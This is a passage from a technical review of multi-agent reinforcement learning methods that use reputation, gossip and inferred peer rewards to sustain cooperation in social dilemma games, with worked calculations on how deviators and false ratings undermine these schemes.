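| 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1.33 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1.35 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.37 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

A rough one-step calculation, which the paper does not make, suggests why a few deviators do so much damage. If cooperators have a reputation of 0.75 and defectors have 0, then at β = 0.6 cooperators keep 0.9 of their reward and defectors keep 0.6. With S = −0.33 and T = 1.33, an agent with four cooperating neighbours gets 3.60 for cooperating and 3.19 for defecting. With three, it gets 2.40 and 2.39, and with two, 1.21 and 1.60. One defecting neighbour therefore removes almost all of the incentive to cooperate. If T rises to 1.35, an agent needs all four neighbours to cooperate. If a tenth of the agents ignore their reputation and defect, about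 a third of agents have at least one of them as a neighbour, and each agent that stops cooperating then weakens its own neighbours' incentive to cooperate.

At β = 0.5, an agent with three cooperating neighbours would still gain 0.34 by cooperating, so the scheme might tolerate some deviators, but nobody has tested this. The 10% result shows that LR2 can be fragile when it can only just sustain cooperation, but it is weaker evidence of how LR2 behaves with a stronger reputation term.

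These deviators ignored ratings but did not falsify them. A false rater has limited influence, because an agent's reputation is the mean of four ratings, each between 0 and 1, but one false rater may still be enough to make defection more rewarding than cooperation. If one of four cooperating neighbours gives 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, then by the same calculation, with β = 0.6 and T = 1.33, the agent gets 3.30 for cooperating and 3.72 for defecting.

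LR2's learned ratings did not clearly produce more cooperation than the fixed rules Ren and colleagues also tested. Image scoring, which rates cooperation as good and defection as bad whoever the partner is, reached cooperation levels of 0.80, 0.53, 0.28 and 0.11, close to LR2's at β = 0.6. Simple standing, which also does not penalise agents for refusing to help someone with a bad reputation, reached 0.42 and 0.37 in the two hardest games, better than LR2 at that setting. LR2's advantage is that no designer has to supply the rule. However, LR2 needs small neighbourhoods, as cooperation was at most 0.01 with eight neighbours instead of four.

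### COOPER

*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in multiplying rewards by reputation. A cooperator that meets a defector gets a negative reward, and the better its reputation, the larger this loss becomes. Under LR2 with β = 0.6, a loss of 0.33 counts as 0.30 for an agent with a reputation of 0.75 and as 0.20 for one with a reputation of 0.

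Their own method, COOPER (Cooperation with Emergent Reputation), does not change rewards. Each agent keeps a private rating of every other agent, from −1 to 1, starting at 0. At each step, the environment pairs agents at random and each agent does three things.

1. It receives the ratings held by its neighbours in a fixed social network, and a learned function combines them with its own.
2. It chooses an action, taking into account its rating of the partner and its own reputation among its neighbours.
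3. A second learned function updates its rating of the partner, using their last two encounters.

The agents learn all of this from environmental reward. The algorithm traces how a rating affects the agent's choice of action and adjusts the rating functions so that actions that earn more reward become more likely. An agent's ratings therefore have to be useful to the agent itself, and it gets no reward for informing others well. The rating scale has no agreed meaning, so one agent may treat 0.7 as a good rating and another may not. The method builds in honesty only by having agents pass on the ratings they actually hold.

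Most experiments used ten agents in a donation game, where a player can give up 0.3 to give its partner 0.5. The clearest evidence that reputation can lead an agent to cooperate comes from placing one COOPER agent among agents with fixed rules. Some of these defected against anyone whose rating was not above 0.5. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate until its rating passed that threshold, and the good ratings it gave its partners then led them to cooperate with one another. In a mixed population, it exploited unconditional cooperators a little but did not defect against them every time. Song and colleagues explain that news of constant defection would have spread to the other agents.

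Ten agents that all used COOPER cooperated 72.6% of the time on a network with a few well-connected hubs. In the Coin game, the improvement over other methods was moderate. Removing gossip noticeably reduced cooperation in the donation game, and removing the function that learns from direct encounters kept cooperation from developing. Larger groups cooperated less after the same number of training steps, at 39.8% with 30 agents and 33.6% with 60. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip spreads too slowly in larger groups, because a rating takes about 1.6 steps through the network to reach another agent in the group of ten and about 3 in the group of 60.

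The rating rules that emerged are strange. In a worked example for a fully connected network, an agent lowers its rating of a partner by 1 after cooperating with the partner and raises the rating by 1 after defecting. It cooperates if the rating is above −0.3 and defects if the rating is below −0.6. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation, worth 0.2 each, and mutual defection, worth 0, so each averages 0.1.

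Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. They show that an agent that defects once and then returns to the rule gets 0.5 followed by −0.3, the same total of 0.2. But an agent that defects every time does better, averaging 0.25, because its partner still cooperates in every second step. In this example the rating records what the rater did, not what its partner did, so it can't deter defection. High cooperation in a group of COOPER agents is therefore weak evidence that they would resist a newcomer that always defects.

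Song and colleagues ran a preliminary test of false gossip. When agents could manipulate the ratings they shared, cooperation in the ten-agent group fell from 72.6% to 47%. This is rare direct evidence on lying, but the paper gives little detail about who lied and how. The starting ratings mattered about as much. Without lying, cooperation was 48% when agents started with random ratings and 38% when they started with the best possible opinion of everyone. False gossip can therefore reduce cooperation, but the size of the effect may depend heavily on the set-up.

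### Gossip Agents

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) fix the rating rules and vary how far opinions travel. The network also changes at every step, because agents talk to whoever is within a certain distance at the time.

An agent's opinion of another lies between −1 and 1. A new observation counts as +1 or −1 and moves the opinion partway towards that value. Each agent then replaces its opinion with the average of the opinions held within its communication radius, including its own. An agent's reputation is the average of all other agents' opinions of it over recent updates, and the learning algorithm adds this reputation to the agent's environmental reward.

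In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 15 agents play in groups of five that change every round, with R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. An agent approves of anyone it sees cooperate, and disapproves of a defector only if the agent itself cooperated. Agents without reputation always defected, while those with reputation cooperated in about 95% of rounds. The incentive is large enough to deter defection, since defecting gains 1 a round and the difference between the best and worst reputation is worth 2. The communication radius made little difference. Agents meet any given peer about every three or four rounds, so they have little need for gossip.

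The rules for Harvest, which has ten agents, are more elaborate. An agent disapproves of a neighbour that takes one of the last two apples in view and approves of one that stands next to such an apple without taking it. If an agent sees no apples, it disapproves of everyone in sight. Agents also disapprove of anyone who fires the time-out beam at an agent in good standing, but not of anyone who fires it at an agent with a bad reputation.

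The average harvest rose above 110 apples per agent with reputation, but without it peaked near 67 and then fell to about 50. As the radius widened, agents gathered more apples and the apples lasted longer. When opinions reached everyone, though, agents shared the harvest less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then faces repeated time-outs from the other agents and has little chance to recover.

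The runs without gossip are weaker evidence about missing links than they appear. In those runs, the algorithm still computes each agent's reputation, and so its shaped reward, from the opinions of the whole population, which someone has to collect. Removing gossip changes what agents see of one another but leaves the incentive in place. Wu and Silva also assume that agents share their opinions truthfully and leave noisy and strategic gossip to future work.

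### How a false rating spreads

Second-hand reports let more witnesses contribute. In MATE, if the owner of a stolen coin stays silent, no other agent sends a penalty. With reputation, any agent that saw the theft can lower the thief's standing, and a single liar's report is weighed against those of everyone who saw what happened.

How agents combine reports with their own observations determines whether honest reports outweigh dishonest ones. The following calculation applies Wu and Silva's rules to ten agents in Harvest. One of them behaves well, eight honest agents hold an opinion of +1 about it, and a liar always reports −1.

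If agents don't share opinions, the average is (8 − 1)/9 = 0.78, so the liar does little damage. If all agents share opinions, one lie changes everyone's opinion to 0.78. If the liar then repeats the lie, the honest agents report 0.78, and the next average is (8 × 0.78 − 1)/9 = 0.58. Without new observations, the well-behaved agent's reputation falls below zero after six steps of a 1,000-step episode. The liar prevails because it is the only agent that never updates its opinion, just as one stubborn agent can set the common token in the synchronised version of MEDIATE.

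New evidence slows this down but may not stop it. If all eight honest agents see the agent behave well at every step, and each gives new observations a weight of 0.1 when updating its opinion, their common opinion still settles at −0.11. The weight has to exceed 1/8 for the agent's reputation to stay positive.

Agents could prevent this by storing what they have seen separately from what they have heard and passing on only what they have seen. The average would then stay at 0.78 however often the liar repeated itself. LR2 avoids the problem because only direct neighbours rate an agent. In COOPER, an agent's own encounters can override gossip, but only about partners it has met. Song and colleagues also propose, but did not test, training agents against liars or having them keep a trust score for each neighbour that falls when that neighbour's gossip does not fit later observations. But a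 trust score needs an agreed scale, which COOPER does not have.

Reputation also gives agents a new reason to lie. A false rating, unlike a false token, can immediately turn third parties against a competitor. In Wu and Silva's Harvest, agents can shoot a player with a bad reputation without harming their own, and the resulting time-out leaves more apples for the liar.

### Judging peers by one's own experience

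*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses no messages between agents. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what it observes next. It then applies this model to its peers' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

The estimates affect an agent's behavior only if its reward depends on them, so the designer gives it a social preference. With benevolence, an agent gains reward when its peers do well on average. With inequity aversion, it loses reward for being ahead of its peers or behind them. Earlier researchers used both preferences but let agents read one another's true rewards.

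In the five-agent version of the Escape Room, three agents must pull the lever before the other two can leave. An agent that has left through the door before knows that leaving is worth 10 and predicts the same for a peer it sees there. Suppose it values the average reward of its peers as much as its own, and two others are already pulling. Pulling is then worth −1 + (10 + 10 − 1 − 1)/4 = 3.5 to it. Refusing is worth −0.5, because the door stays shut and the two pullers still get −1 each. A naive learner counts only its own reward, so it refuses, since pulling gives it −1 and refusing gives it 0.

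Mohamed and colleagues compared these agents with naive learners and with agents that see true rewards, over eight runs each. The table gives the group's total environmental reward, with the lowest individual return in brackets.

| Game and preference | Naive learners | True peer rewards | Own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, benevolence | −0.3 (−0.3) | 17.0 (−1) | 15.7 (−1) |
| Escape Room, inequity aversion | −0.3 (−0.3) | 17.0 (−1) | 17.0 (−1) |
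| Clean Up, benevolence | 248 (5) | 1,530 (0) | 1,286 (83) |
| Clean Up, inequity aversion | 248 (5) | 964 (96) | 1,353 (252) |
| Harvest, benevolence | 211 (28) | 657 (1) | 416 (9) |
| Harvest, inequity aversion | 211 (28) | −1,935 (−771) | 271 (0) |

For benevolence, the estimates change how strongly the algorithm reinforces each action and leave the reward alone. For inequity aversion, they change the reward, and the agent also counts what it expects its peers to earn later. This choice mattered in the Escape Room, where inequity aversion failed completely when it only changed how strongly the algorithm reinforced actions.

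Agents using estimated rewards did almost as well as agents using true rewards in the Escape Room, and did better in Clean Up under inequity aversion. True rewards can mislead in Clean Up because an agent that has just eaten an apple looks far ahead of one that is cleaning the river, although the cleaner will soon have apples too. Agents that saw true rewards and were strongly averse to being ahead stopped eating. The estimates correct this by including a forecast of later earnings, so their advantage comes from looking ahead, not from estimating rewards as such.

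In Harvest, the estimates fell well short. The reward model relied on image features that the policy had learned for other purposes, and the penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what it learned. The gain over naive learning also needs careful interpretation, because a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward and ignored the other agents reached a total of 302, with a lowest return of 31. The estimates beat this control by 114, only slightly more than that margin's statistical uncertainty of about 100. Using true rewards raised the total further, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent.

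### When peers differ or are hard to see

An agent that uses a model of its own reward to estimate a peer's will get it wrong if the peer values things differently. Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild case in Clean Up, where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Agents using their own models achieved a similar group total to agents given their peers' true rewards, and their poorest agent did better. But in both groups, agents didn't account for the difference in values when sharing, and the two that valued apples more ate about as many as the others.

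This case is easy because every agent is still rewarded for apples and only the amount is wrong. If peers earn rewards from events that the agent has never found rewarding, its model has no basis for estimating those rewards. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that agents could correct their estimates by observing their peers' choices.

Inequity aversion failed more seriously when agents saw only a 15-by-15 window. It collapsed even though the estimates of current rewards were as accurate as before. The forecasts caused this by comparing situations in different parts of the map, which produced gaps between agents that did not exist. They also ruined cooperation among agents that knew the true rewards. Benevolent agents maintained their production in Clean Up and still gathered several times as much as naive learners in Harvest.

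### What inference costs

Without messages, no agent can withhold, lose or falsify one. An agent can still try to look worse off than it is, but it has to behave that way, for example by leaving apples uneaten, whereas it could send a false report without giving anything up. With inference, agents also don't have to disclose their rewards, as they do in DRIVE.

In exchange, each agent needs its peers' observations and actions during training. If every agent sees the whole map, an agent could reconstruct a peer's view from its own, but if views are restricted, the peer or a central system has to supply the data. Outside a simulation, this would add another channel where messages can fail and agents can lie. The data may matter a lot in four-player Coin, where agents can't tell which of the others owns a coin. An agent that had its peers' observations could recognise the victim of a theft from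 its own experience of losing a coin, but otherwise it would know only that somebody lost 2.

The computation also grows with the square of the number of agents, because each of N agents applies its model to all N streams of experience. Twelve agents need 144 evaluations per step.

Inference gives an agent a reason to care about its peers but no way to make them care in return. All members of a group had the same preference in the main experiments, so the results do not show what happens when one member is selfish. The Escape Room results suggest that a selfish member would do well. Even when all the agents were equally benevolent, the same three pulled the lever in every episode and lost 1 each, while the same two collected 10.

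Mohamed and colleagues reduced this inequality with a ledger, in which each agent estimates everyone's past returns and discounts its own gains while it is ahead of the others. With the ledger, five inequity-averse agents shared the lever and each had a net gain, but the group's total was about a quarter below the best possible. Because each agent applies the discount to itself, a selfish agent could leave it out.
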